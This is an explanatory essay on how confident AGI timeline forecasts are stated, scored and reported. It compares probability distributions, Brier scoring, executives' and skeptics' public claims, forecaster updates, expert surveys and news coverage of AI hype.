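# Confident AI Capability Forecasts and Their Effect on Public and Policymaker Judgment of AI Risk

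## What is a capability forecast, and what makes one sound certain?

A capability forecast is a prediction of what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do, and by when. Researchers, company leaders and professional forecasters regularly make such predictions, such as "By 2030 an AI system will run a small company without help" or "No machine will do a plumber's job before 2060". Officials use these forecasts when they decide how soon a safety law has to be ready, and voters hear them in the news. Some forecasters attach probabilities to their predictions, while others present them as certain.

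A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a named level of ability, most often artificial general intelligence (AGI). By one definition, AGI is AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has historically set the bar a little higher, according to TIME, defining AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans" at most such work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the US research organisation RAND, collects eight definitions. One requires AI to match a well-educated adult across ten cognitive abilities, and another requires it to change the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

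The choice of definition can move the date by decades. In a 2023 survey, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when all labour would be fully automated. Their combined answers gave even odds of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. Part of the gap may reflect the time businesses need to put a machine to work once it exists. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a laboratory first has a system with the ability, when many people use it, and when it measurably changes jobs or national security. A computer scientist who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who says "no major labour impact until 2045" may both be right.

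Any definition of AGI will leave some vagueness. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay Forethought published in March 2026, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers planning their route from the valley find "inside the cloud" a useful idea, but once they are up in the thickening mist, they can't agree on when they entered it. Ord thinks AI has already reached this unclear stage, as a February 2026 piece in *Nature* argued that existing AI should count as AGI. He sets a higher bar but grants that the point is debatable. So when a forecast gives a date but no definition, listeners don't know what is supposed to happen by then, and the forecaster has some room to claim afterwards that it happened.

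### One forecast, five sentences

Suppose a forecaster chooses a definition of AGI and writes down how likely it is to arrive in each period. The numbers are invented.

| Period | Chance AGI arrives in this period | Chance it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 12% | 22% |
| 2029 | 8% | 30% |
| 2030 | 7% | 37% |
| 2031 | 7% | 44% |
| 2032 | 6% | 50% |
| 2033 to 2040 | 25% | 75% |
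| Later or never | 25% | |

This is a probability distribution, which spreads 100% over all possible dates, including "never". The most likely date, the mode, is 2028. The median, the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened, is the end of 2032. It is later than the mode because the possible dates extend much further into the future than towards the present. The distribution has no average date because "never" can't be averaged with a year. Real forecasts often have this lopsided shape. The forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, peaks in 2028, though he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then.

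Most people who discuss timelines in public give a point forecast, a single date without a range or a probability. Our forecaster could honestly say any of five different things.

The statement "AGI could arrive as soon as 2027" can be true even if the chance of that is only 10%. It leaves out the 90% chance that AGI won't arrive that soon, and some evidence suggests that listeners won't infer it. *It can become 5 °C warmer* (Teigen, Filkukova and Hohle, 2018) reports five experiments in which participants read graphs and statements about global warming, sea level and similar topics. People used "can" for the most extreme values in a range, however improbable, but also believed that outcomes that "can" happen were substantially likely. The same held for "could" and "may". The experiments dealt with climate rather than dates, but "as soon as" also picks out the edge of a range. Toby Ord lists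 forecasting when AGI could arrive, instead of when it will, as a common mistake about timelines, according to the interview summary *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026).

A forecaster names 2028 as the "most likely" year for AGI to arrive, but gives that year only a 12% chance and thinks it 78% likely that 2028 will end without AGI. "Most likely" means only that no other single year has a better chance, and it is easy to mistake for "likely".

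"Expected in 2032" gives the median year for AGI, which is usually a fairer summary than the mode, but the forecaster gives 2032 only a 6% chance, less than any of the five years before it. Ord writes that almost everyone would understand "4 years" as something like "between 3 and 5 years". Yet the chance that AGI arrives within a year either side of 2032 is only about 16%, if the 25% for 2033 to 2040 is spread evenly. He adds that most people treat a named year as the moment when they may start complaining that nothing has happened. This is an observation he hasn't tested, though it sounds right.

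The forecast "There is a 30% chance by the end of 2029" gives a probability and a deadline, so anyone can check it later. It doesn't specify how the remaining 70% is divided between later dates and "never". Someone who puts all of that 70% on 2030 and someone who puts it all on "never" could both make this forecast, but they would want very different things from a government.

The last row of the table gives a 25% chance that AGI arrives after 2040 or never arrives, and the forecaster hasn't said how that 25% is split between the two. A reader who heard only "It may never happen" from this forecaster would take them for a sceptic, even though they think there is a 75% chance of AGI by 2040.

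All five sentences are true, yet a journalist could quote each one from a different person and report a controversy. Ord suspects that a substantial part of the disagreement about timelines arises this way. People who are worried or excited about AI say it might transform the world within a few years, while more cautious people say ten or twenty years is more likely. Both statements are true under Ord's own distribution.

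Reporters can also mistake the gap between mode and median for a change in the forecast. When Kokotajlo's group published a new forecasting model, the *Washington Post* compared the old mode with his new median, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The group concedes that it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently. A reporter who made the same comparison with the invented forecast would write that the forecaster had pushed AGI back four years, from 2028 to 2032, even though the forecast had not changed.

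A forecast's median also moves later as years pass without AGI. If 2027 passes without it, the forecaster removes that row and divides its 10% among the remaining rows in proportion to their probabilities. If the probability for 2033 to 2040 is spread evenly across those years, the median moves from 2032 to 2034. Another year without AGI moves it to 2036. People who remember only "2032" will think the forecaster keeps postponing the date, even though the forecaster has only applied the original table.

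### Calibration and the price of overstating

One outcome can't show much about whether a forecaster's probabilities are good, because an event given a 30% chance may or may not happen. Many forecasts together can show the forecaster's calibration, which is the match between stated confidence and how often the speaker is right. Someone who says "80% sure" on a hundred occasions should be right on about eighty of them. The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that applies psychology to policy, cites nine physicians who judged whether patients had pneumonia and were right only about 20% of the time when they felt 80% sure. It compares them with US weather forecasters, who saw rain 80% of the time when they said there was an 80% chance of it. The consultancy attributes the difference to feedback, because the weather forecasters learned within hours whether they had been right, thousands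 of times over.

AGI, if it arrives, arrives once. Sarma and colleagues name the lack of resolved forecasts as a central weakness of the field, which leaves forecasters to test themselves on nearer milestones. To do that they need a way of keeping score, and the usual one comes from the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where an event that happens counts as 1 and one that doesn't counts as 0. On the simple version for yes-or-no questions, zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier summed over both answers, which doubles the numbers, and some statisticians put a minus sign in front so that higher is better.)

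Take the claim that AGI will arrive by the end of 2029, and suppose the true chance is 30%. A forecaster who says 30% has a gap of 0.7 if it happens and 0.3 if it doesn't. The squares are 0.49 and 0.09, and the average, weighted by the true chance, is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. A forecaster who says 95% does almost perfectly if it happens, with 0.0025, and very badly otherwise, with 0.9025. The average comes to 0.6325, three times as much. For a true chance p and a stated probability q, the general result is

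p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term on the right comes from the event's own unpredictability, so no forecaster can avoid it. The second is the error added by stating a probability other than the true chance, and it is lowest when q equals p. The formula also applies to confident denials. Someone who says AGI certainly won't arrive by then gets an average score of 0.30, and someone who says it certainly will gets 0.70. The denial does better here only because 30% is closer to zero than to 100%. If the true chance were 70%, the two scores would be reversed.

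A scoring rule is proper if forecasters cannot improve their average score by stating a probability other than the one they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) note in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that such rules encourage honesty. Brier wrote that a forecaster is "fooling nobody but himself" if he tries to beat the system by putting down only zeros and ones without the skill to back them.

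That protection depends on how forecasters are rewarded. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) describes football prediction tournaments in the mathematics department at York and explains why they should not have a winner-takes-all prize. With a few games left, someone in second or third place who believes the chances in a match are 55% to 45% is more likely to win the prize by submitting 100% to 0%. Public forecasting seems to me closer to a winner-takes-all contest than to proper scoring, because the interviews go to the person who named the right year rather than to someone who gave that year a 12% chance.

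The Brier score is also limited because it penalizes a missed catastrophe and a false alarm equally. MacKay shows that proper scores can penalize the two differently, for example in earthquake forecasting. Anyone using a forecast to plan for dangerous AI will care about the difference between these errors.

A forecaster can sound certain and still score well if they know enough to justify the certainty. If it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but can't tell anyone which days to take an umbrella. Brier thought the most useful forecasts were generally those near 0 and 100%, provided the forecaster had the skill to make them.

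### Doubt about the date and doubt about the evidence

A forecaster can be unsure in two ways, and a single percentage expresses only one of them. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review by van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019) in *Royal Society Open Science*, separates direct uncertainty, which is about the fact itself, from indirect uncertainty, which is about the quality of the evidence behind a claim. If someone flips a coin and covers it before anyone looks, the one-half chance of heads expresses direct uncertainty. If you then suspect that the man who gave you the coin is a trickster, it may have two heads, and your doubt about whether one half was the right number is indirect uncertainty. In a courtroom, the probability that the accused is guilty expresses direct uncertainty, while doubt about the forensic expert's competence is indirect.

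Two people might both say "30% by the end of 2029", one after counting a long record of similar cases and the other after extending a few trend lines towards a level of ability that nobody has defined precisely. Their forecasts have the same direct uncertainty but different indirect uncertainty. That difference ought to matter to a minister, if only because the second forecast may be quite different in six months. The invented table has the same weakness. It gives 2031 a chance of 7% and 2032 a chance of 6%, and no method available today could justify that one-point difference.

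Some professions state the two levels separately. Medical reviewers use a scale called GRADE, which runs from one plus sign for very low-quality evidence to four for high-quality evidence. The US National Intelligence Council has recommended that analysts attach high, medium or low confidence to their judgments, depending on the information behind them. An AI forecaster could write, "30% by the end of 2029, low confidence, because I am extrapolating from benchmarks". Alternatively, the forecaster could widen the distribution to reflect doubt about the evidence.

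Van der Bles and colleagues wrote mainly about past and present facts, such as how many tigers live in India. Forecasts also involve events that haven't been decided yet, so their framework needs some adapting. AGI timelines involve both, because whether current methods are sufficient is a fact nobody knows yet, while next decade's investment is undecided. The reviewers' ranking of nine ways to express direct uncertainty carries over fairly easily. At the top is a full probability distribution, and below it are ranges, defined categories and loose words such as "probably". Near the bottom, the speaker gives a figure without mentioning uncertainty, and at the very bottom, the speaker denies that there is any. As far as the reviewers knew in 2019, nobody had directly studied how audiences respond to those last two.

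### Ways of sounding certain

Confident framing is wording that conveys more certainty than the speaker's evidence or stated probabilities can support. A mismatch with the stated probabilities is easier to catch, because anyone can compare what the speaker says in an interview with the distribution they published. Brown's *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts* quotes the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who called the habit of leaving out uncertainty "an extreme form of inconsistency". A mismatch with the evidence is harder to show. Someone who sincerely believes 95% and says "almost certainly" is being consistent, but may still be badly overconfident.

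The simplest forecast that sounds certain is a bare date, such as "AGI in 2028". Leaving out the uncertainty often involves no bad faith. Van der Bles and colleagues point out that the UK's statistics office reported 1.44 million unemployed people in the summer of 2017 without mentioning any margin of error, which was ordinary practice. But readers of unemployment figures can at least assume that the number comes from a large survey, whereas a date for AGI may come from a detailed model or a hunch.

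Settled-engineering framing, as in "we know how to build it", removes the indirect uncertainty. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the company was confident "we know how to build AGI", with the qualifier "as we have traditionally understood it". Strictly read, he gave no date or probability and claimed only that the remaining work is a matter of carrying out a known recipe. Listeners may still infer a near date from this, which the speaker never has to defend. The qualifier also ties the claim to a definition that most listeners won't have in mind.

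Others claim that someone will inevitably build the technology, whatever anybody decides. This is also a forecast of how governments, investors and voters will behave, usually made without evidence about any of them. A milder speaker is certain about the outcome but open about the date, as in "it might take three years or thirty, but it's coming". That claim is modest about timing, but it rules out "never", which the invented table includes in its last 25%. Listeners hear a range of dates and may not notice that "never" has been left out.

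A flat denial such as "this won't happen for decades" is also a capability forecast. It puts a probability close to zero on every year before the 2040s, though people easily hear it as caution or as no forecast at all. A speaker who held the beliefs in the table and said this would be ignoring a 75% chance that it will happen sooner. A speaker who held different beliefs should still give listeners what the person who names 2028 should give them, a number for the chance of being wrong and some account of the evidence.

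## How do AI experts and company leaders state their timelines in public?

In January 2025, Sam Altman claimed that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised language models for many years, replied within a day in *Sam Altman thinks that AGI is basically a solved problem*. Marcus writes that an MIT professor had just asked him how he could be so confident that OpenAI wasn't very close. He answered with a list of long-known problems for which he saw no principled solution. Models did well on questions that resembled their training data but did poorly on small variations. OpenAI's o1, for example, scored 30% worse on problems from the Putnam mathematics competition after minor changes such as new variable names. Models also still invented facts.

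If nobody has a principled fix for the well-known problems on this list, the remaining work isn't settled engineering. AGI could still be near, because more training sometimes removes a problem before anyone understands it. Marcus gave good evidence that Altman had overstated what OpenAI knew, but weaker evidence about when AGI would arrive. His examples also came from models that OpenAI has since replaced several times. Near the end, he asked himself whether he was absolutely certain that AGI was not in clear sight, and answered, "No; I am a scientist". That answer is consistent with his thinking the chance was 1% or 40%. Someone who reads only the title will miss this concession and will probably attribute the phrase "solved problem" to Altman, though it is Marcus's.

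By December 2026 Altman was making grander claims, saying that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). On a podcast released a few days later he said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", as Sanders (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI advances so fast that people can no longer understand or control it. "Eve" implies that this point is very close, but it has no agreed threshold, as Sanders points out, so no one could show that the prediction had failed.

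In the same conversation, Altman said it was hard to have a strong intuition about what models much smarter than people could do, or how quickly. He also said his confidence that nothing would go wrong for people if AI were allowed to improve itself without limits was "not super-high", and that governments would need to restrict how far this goes. This is a serious caveat from the head of an AI company, but it concerns harm to people. He expressed no comparable doubt that the technology would work.

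"I'd say I'm basically 70 to 80% there," Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of AGI around the start of April 2026, as Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we're to AGI*. The figure is his estimate of how much of the work OpenAI had done, not the probability that it would succeed. It assumes that somebody knows how much work AGI requires, which Marcus and Altman were arguing about. Brockman added that it was "extremely clear" AGI would come "within the next couple years". By AGI he meant a system that could do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer, though its abilities would be "jagged", meaning superhuman at some tasks and poor at others. That is a narrower target than most listeners would guess from the term.

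### Earliest dates, deadlines and ranges

In *Startups and academics clash*, Barfield (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as saying that AGI "could come as early as 2026". Amodei gave only the earliest date in his range, so the absence of AGI with 2026 almost over can't contradict his forecast.

In 2025 TIME compared Amodei's remark with two others. Altman had predicted AGI within Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, had predicted it in five to ten years. TIME called Hassabis rather pessimistic by the industry's standards. But Amodei had given an earliest date, Altman a deadline and Hassabis a range. Amodei could have expected AGI in 2031, within Hassabis's range, and still made his remark. The three may well have disagreed, but it is impossible to tell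 by how much from these quotations.

Hassabis is the easiest of the company leaders to follow over time, because he nearly always gives his timeline in years. In 2023 he told a conference that AGI could be "just a few years, maybe within a decade away" (Fortune, 2023). His 2026 statements appear in 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese report on an interview he gave to the *Wall Street Journal*. The last column below converts each statement to calendar dates.

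| When he spoke | What he said | What that means in dates |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | A few years, maybe within a decade | By 2033 |
| 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 |
| April 2026 | Very likely within five years | By spring 2031 |
| June 2026 | Three to five years, with an error of no more than one year | Mid-2029 to mid-2031, give or take a year |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

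The far end of Hassabis's range moved two years later between 2023 and 2025, then came forward by about six years. His June statement included a one-year margin of error, but four months later the middle of his range had moved from about mid-2030 to about spring 2029. The new range still fits inside the old one once the margin is added, so he didn't contradict himself, but he should probably have stated a wider margin. He also hasn't attached a probability to most of these ranges, so "two to three years" could mean that he gives them 50% or 90%.

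Hassabis is clearer than his rivals about what he is forecasting. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, and in February 2026 he proposed a test for it. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), a report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, describes the test. An AI would have only the scientific knowledge that people had before 1901, and would have to derive what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity, without hints. Almost no living scientist could pass this test, so his "two to three years" is a bolder forecast than Brockman's "next couple years".

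Hassabis also names obstacles. In January 2026 he said that the problem of getting AI to learn continuously, as people do after they leave school, "has not been cracked yet" (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*). In April he called computing power the biggest bottleneck. Listeners can learn from caveats like these what would have to go right, and a later interviewer can ask whether it has.

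### Announcing that AGI is here

In the spring of 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had already arrived. He defined it as an AI agent that creates a billion-dollar app that goes viral for a while and then "kind of dies away", a definition Buntz calls modest. Asked to picture something more lasting, Huang said, "The odds of 100,000 of those agents building Nvidia is 0%." A listener could conclude from that interview that machines now match people, or that they'll never run a serious company, and could quote Huang to support either view.

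Brockman went further than his own "70 to 80%" five months later, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reproduces an account of the press briefing. Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", suggested that people might one day date its beginning to Astra, and thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he replied that the term no longer had contractual consequences, as it once had in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He closed with "Welcome to the AGI era."

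Every sentence is hedged except the last, which was made for headlines. The remark about the contract also matters, because OpenAI had a reason to be careful about declaring AGI while a declaration had legal effects. By September 2026, a loose announcement had much smaller consequences for the company. Siegler concludes that Brockman was using AGI as a marketing term, since nobody can agree on a definition.

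### Confident denials

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the news agency AFP in early 2025 that people would not reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs", the large language models behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. Barfield contrasted this with the forecasts of Altman and Amodei, but the word "just" weakens the contrast because LeCun ruled out only scaling by itself. His statement would be consistent with human-level AI in 2028 if researchers combined scaling with other methods, and he gave no date that anyone could check.

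The same goes for the survey that Barfield cites in LeCun's support. More than three-quarters of respondents to a poll by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, agreed that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. They were asked about an approach, but a newspaper reader could easily mistake their answer for a forecast that AGI is decades away. The answer is still relevant to settled-engineering framing. If most academic researchers doubt that current approaches are enough, a company leader who presents them as sufficient should give the public some reason to think the researchers are wrong.

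Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, came closer to giving a timeline when he told AFP that human intelligence was so outstanding that computers would take "a long time, if ever" to match it. His answer allows for the possibility that they never will, which the company leaders' ranges leave out. But he gave no number, and "a long time" from a skeptic could mean fifteen years or two hundred.

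Headlines sometimes make an expert's denial sound stronger than it was. Buntz writes in the rest of his headline that a prominent cognitive scientist, Marcus, "says we're nowhere close". In the remarks that follow, Marcus argues that scaling is fading as a method, that language models make stupid mistakes and that AGI "might not even be the right goal", but he doesn't say when AGI might arrive or how far off it is. A reader who saw only the headline would have learned that one expert thinks AGI is 70 to 80% finished and another thinks it is nowhere near, although neither had given a probability.

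### One group's dates, from 2025 to 2026

The AI Futures Project publishes full probability distributions and defines its milestones, but readers have still misread its forecasts. *AI 2027*, published in 2025 by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, is a month-by-month scenario in which AI automates its own development. A scenario has to give each event a date, and the authors chose roughly the course they thought most likely. Many people took the title as a prediction that these events would happen in 2027, so when the group moved its dates later, it seemed to be backing away from a promise.

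The dates moved earlier again in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) revised the forecasts for an Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

They listed their reasons, so a reader can see which parts were measurement and which were judgment. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks the length of the coding tasks that models can complete, counted in the time a person would need. This length had kept growing fast with new models, and Kokotajlo now thought it was doubling every four months rather than every five and a half. He also changed his requirement for an Automated Coder, from completing tasks that take a person three years with an 80% success rate to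 completing one-year tasks at the same rate, because a new Claude model had impressed him. That change may have been sensible, but it was a judgment that did not follow from any measurement.

On 10 November 2026 the group published another update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), under the headline "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is a rapid burst of progress in which AI systems build better AI systems. All the forecasters thought that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. At that point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team in the world working without AI. The forecasters gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

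The headline isn't dishonest. The authors did think the first milestone likely in 2027, and "looks like" is a hedge of sorts. Anyone who read only that line would still miss several things:

- At the low end of their range, they thought AI able to do all white-collar work was more likely *not* to arrive before 2028.
- They assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown", and the same post urges an industry-wide pause. Their forecast describes what happens if people ignore their advice.
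- They had written the post quickly, because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that it might contain modelling errors, though they thought these very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.
- Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their own forecasts had given less than a 4% chance to the pace of progress they now believed in.

The last of these should worry readers most. "After all" suggests that *AI 2027* had been right from the start, but its authors had been surprised, and they say they couldn't reach strong conclusions about why their model had failed. Their methods give dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028.

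Much of the revision is based on a single report, in which METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI itself. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI. METR also said it would not be surprised by a total speed-up anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. At 1.3 times, with the same 80% share, AI would account for a speed-up of only about 1.2 times.

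Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, then changed his mind. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) objects that METR measured progress towards automating AI research, which leaves open whether automated researchers would soon produce AI that beats top experts at everything. People with long timelines mostly dispute that later step. They think it needs things that clever researchers can't supply alone, such as data from fields outside AI, so METR's report gives them no reason to change their minds.

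Tadepalli also doubts that AI accounts for most of Anthropic's speed. Companies that find their researchers working faster will give them more computing power for experiments, and a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt implies that doubling the growth of that computing power would by itself speed up progress about 1.24 times. In informal polls on the company's chat system, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them work up to 12 times faster. Tadepalli used a more cautious factor of seven in his explainer, but he now calculates that this would mean Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models, which he finds unbelievable. When OpenAI asked its researchers how much they would give up for frontier AI, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its people, which Tadepalli converts to a factor of about 1.3.

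That comparison is looser than he makes it look. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use the best models instead of GPT-5.2, an older model that was already useful, so the 1.3 figure leaves out whatever they had gained from GPT-5.2. His argument that METR's report doesn't settle the later step seems much stronger, and it affects the claim for which Lifland and colleagues gave 35 to 65%.

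Tadepalli is a careful critic and quotes that range correctly, but his next sentence is "In short, they predict superintelligence in 2027." Within two weeks, he had turned a forecast that might have been below even odds into an unqualified prediction, even though he had read the whole post and was arguing for caution.

### What researchers answer in surveys

Katja Grace's 2023 survey seems like a useful check on the company leaders' timelines because it asked everyone in a defined group, whereas journalists choose whom to interview. Its median forecasts were 2047 for machines outdoing people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues still counted it as the latest large expert survey in early 2026, so the figures that journalists can quote as "what experts think" predate most of the models discussed in this section.

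The survey's answers were also unstable. In a survey one year earlier, the median for the first milestone was 2060, 13 years later, and the median for full automation was 2164, 48 years later. Hassabis's dates have moved much less. Sarma and colleagues add that rewording a question can shift the estimates by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition of the milestone stays the same. For example, researchers can ask for the year by which the event is as likely as not, or for the chance that it happens within the next twenty years. Someone with a settled probability distribution in mind would give consistent answers to both. A shift of ten to fifteen years suggests that many respondents work out an estimate only when asked.

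The surveys are still useful because they show that in 2023 a large group of researchers, most of whom had no product to launch, expected machines to outdo people at everything well within the lifetimes of today's students, but much later than the chief executives did. Part of the difference comes from definitions, since doing every task better and more cheaply than people is harder than Brockman's computer work or Huang's app. Other methods also give earlier dates than the surveys. Central estimates from prediction markets and from models based on computing power fall in the 2030s, and Metaculus forecasts for certain AGI milestones went from about fifty years away to about five.

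Sarma and colleagues find that people who share a definition, training and an employer still have real disagreements when they look at the same data. "Experts say 2047" is therefore as misleading as "AGI in 2028", though it sounds much more sober, because both leave out the spread of forecasts. That spread is most of what a policymaker needs to know in a field this divided.

### What news outlets do with the claims

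Most people encounter these statements in news stories, where a reporter has chosen the speaker. That choice seems to matter a good deal. For *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) had three graduate students code 208 articles about AI published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. Overall, 46% of the articles stressed AI's benefits and 37% stressed its costs. Of the 52 articles that quoted only people invested in the product under discussion, 71% leaned towards benefits, compared with 12% of the 41 that quoted no such person.

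Some of the link between quotations and tone comes from the choice of story. A reporter covering a product launch calls the company, while one covering a scandal calls other sources, so the quotations don't necessarily cause the tone. Reporters can also raise criticism themselves. Among articles that quoted only invested people, 38% of those in the *New York Times* still stressed costs, against 7% in the *Wall Street Journal*.

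Vicsek and colleagues found little hype overall. Disappointment with AI was more common than grand promises, which usually appeared in one or two sentences linked to someone from the industry. But articles that quoted only people with a stake in AI were almost four times as likely to describe a bright future as articles that quoted only people without one.

The study is of limited use on timelines because its articles predate ChatGPT and hardly mention AGI. The coders also ignored whether a writer presented a benefit as possible or certain, except when an article called it unlikely, so the results don't show whether reporters kept or dropped a speaker's hedges.

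João Magalhães and Rik Smit found a different kind of certainty in later coverage, from June 2020 to September 2023, in the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo*. University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises their finding as "open-ended technological inevitability", meaning that journalists treated AI's impact as unavoidable but its course as uncertain. Journalists also reported power struggles between companies, governments and citizens, and compared AI to nuclear weapons. This is the same forecast as "three years or thirty, but it's coming". Magalhães thinks the coverage served the interests of big technology companies, and that reporters should have given more space to people who want to resist the technology. One can doubt his recommendation, since giving space to resistance is also an editorial choice, and still accept that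 the newspapers were in no position to forecast that AI's impact was unavoidable.

Older research found that reporters relied heavily on companies. *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* is Nielsen's review of that work for the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford. In a 2018 study of British outlets, nearly 60% of articles concerned industry products, initiatives or announcements, and a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Canadian researchers found few critical voices. Nielsen concludes that coverage often takes claims about what AI can do, or might do in future, at face value. Vicsek and colleagues found a cautious tone instead, though the countries, years and outlets differ. Both accounts show reporters often quoting companies, and about three-quarters of the American articles cited somebody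 from one.

No study here covers the AGI headlines of 2026, but coverage of the Brockman briefing shows how a headline can drop a speaker's hedge. Brockman said it was "not unreasonable to feel" that AGI had arrived, but the headline from Constantin (2026) was *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. Fried (2026) put the briefing's unhedged closing line in the headline, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, and some of the doubt directly below it, where executives say that the model "could mark the moment". By late October, 程 joked in passing that the company next door to Google had got its AGI the month before.

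Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* (2026) correctly reports Hassabis's forecast of AGI in two to three years, but it is headlined "Now Expects AGI Within Three Years". The headline leaves out the lower end of his range. That is a small omission and understandable given the space, but it turns the range into a deadline, which people will remember in 2030.

### Why they talk this way

Critics first point to money to explain confident timelines. When Altman said OpenAI knew how to build AGI, Al-Sibai wrote in *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Figured Out How to Build AGI* that the claim fitted the company's business proposition perfectly, because a known recipe needs only more money and computing power. Kersting told AFP that businesses had made big investments "and they have to pay off". By his account, a leader who warns that the technology is so dangerous that only he can be trusted with it also has a commercial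 motive.

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) distinguishes ordinary hype, which promises something soon and then disappoints, from "deep hype", which promises to transform civilisation at some undefined point in the future. Nobody can yet check such a promise, so it can hold attention and investment for much longer. The vagueness also lets investors with different hopes read their own into the same word. He argues that venture capital thrives on this uncertainty, and that the sense of inevitability created by deep hype makes democratic regulation look obsolete.

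The theory fits phrases like "the eve of the singularity" and a "spiritual concept" of AGI very well, but it doesn't explain the shrinking dates. A speaker who wanted to keep a promise uncheckable would not move from "within a decade" to "two to three years", or propose a test that involves rediscovering relativity. The paper is theoretical and based on a selection of statements and documents from AGI's promoters, and a different selection might have led to a different conclusion. Its point about unverifiable promises also applies to confident denials such as "a long time, if ever", which can't be proven wrong either.

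Plenty of evidence suggests that many of these people mean what they say. Hassabis pitched DeepMind to investors in 2010 with the plan "Step one: Solve intelligence", and says that people were "quite confused" (McDowell, 2026). It wasn't an obvious way to raise money at the time. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that some AI company researchers they respect expect automated AI research even sooner than they do, and say so in private as well as in public. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on the future of AI at Cambridge, told AFP that people who are very optimistic about current techniques are more likely to join the companies that use them. The companies' leaders and staff will then be sincere but also more optimistic than the field as a whole.

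Sincere belief and commercial interest can lead a speaker to say the same thing, so listeners have trouble telling them apart. Statements that go against a speaker's interest are more informative. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast his company moves, and in December he called for limits on AI that improves itself. Kersting would presumably count both statements as marketing. He may be right, but if boasts and warnings both count as marketing, his theory gives us no way to decide which to believe.

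Forecasters outside the companies have motives too. Lifland and colleagues want a pause and think there is little time to get one, so they had a reason to choose an urgent headline. Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks fail outside what they were trained on, so it would embarrass him if language models soon led to AGI.

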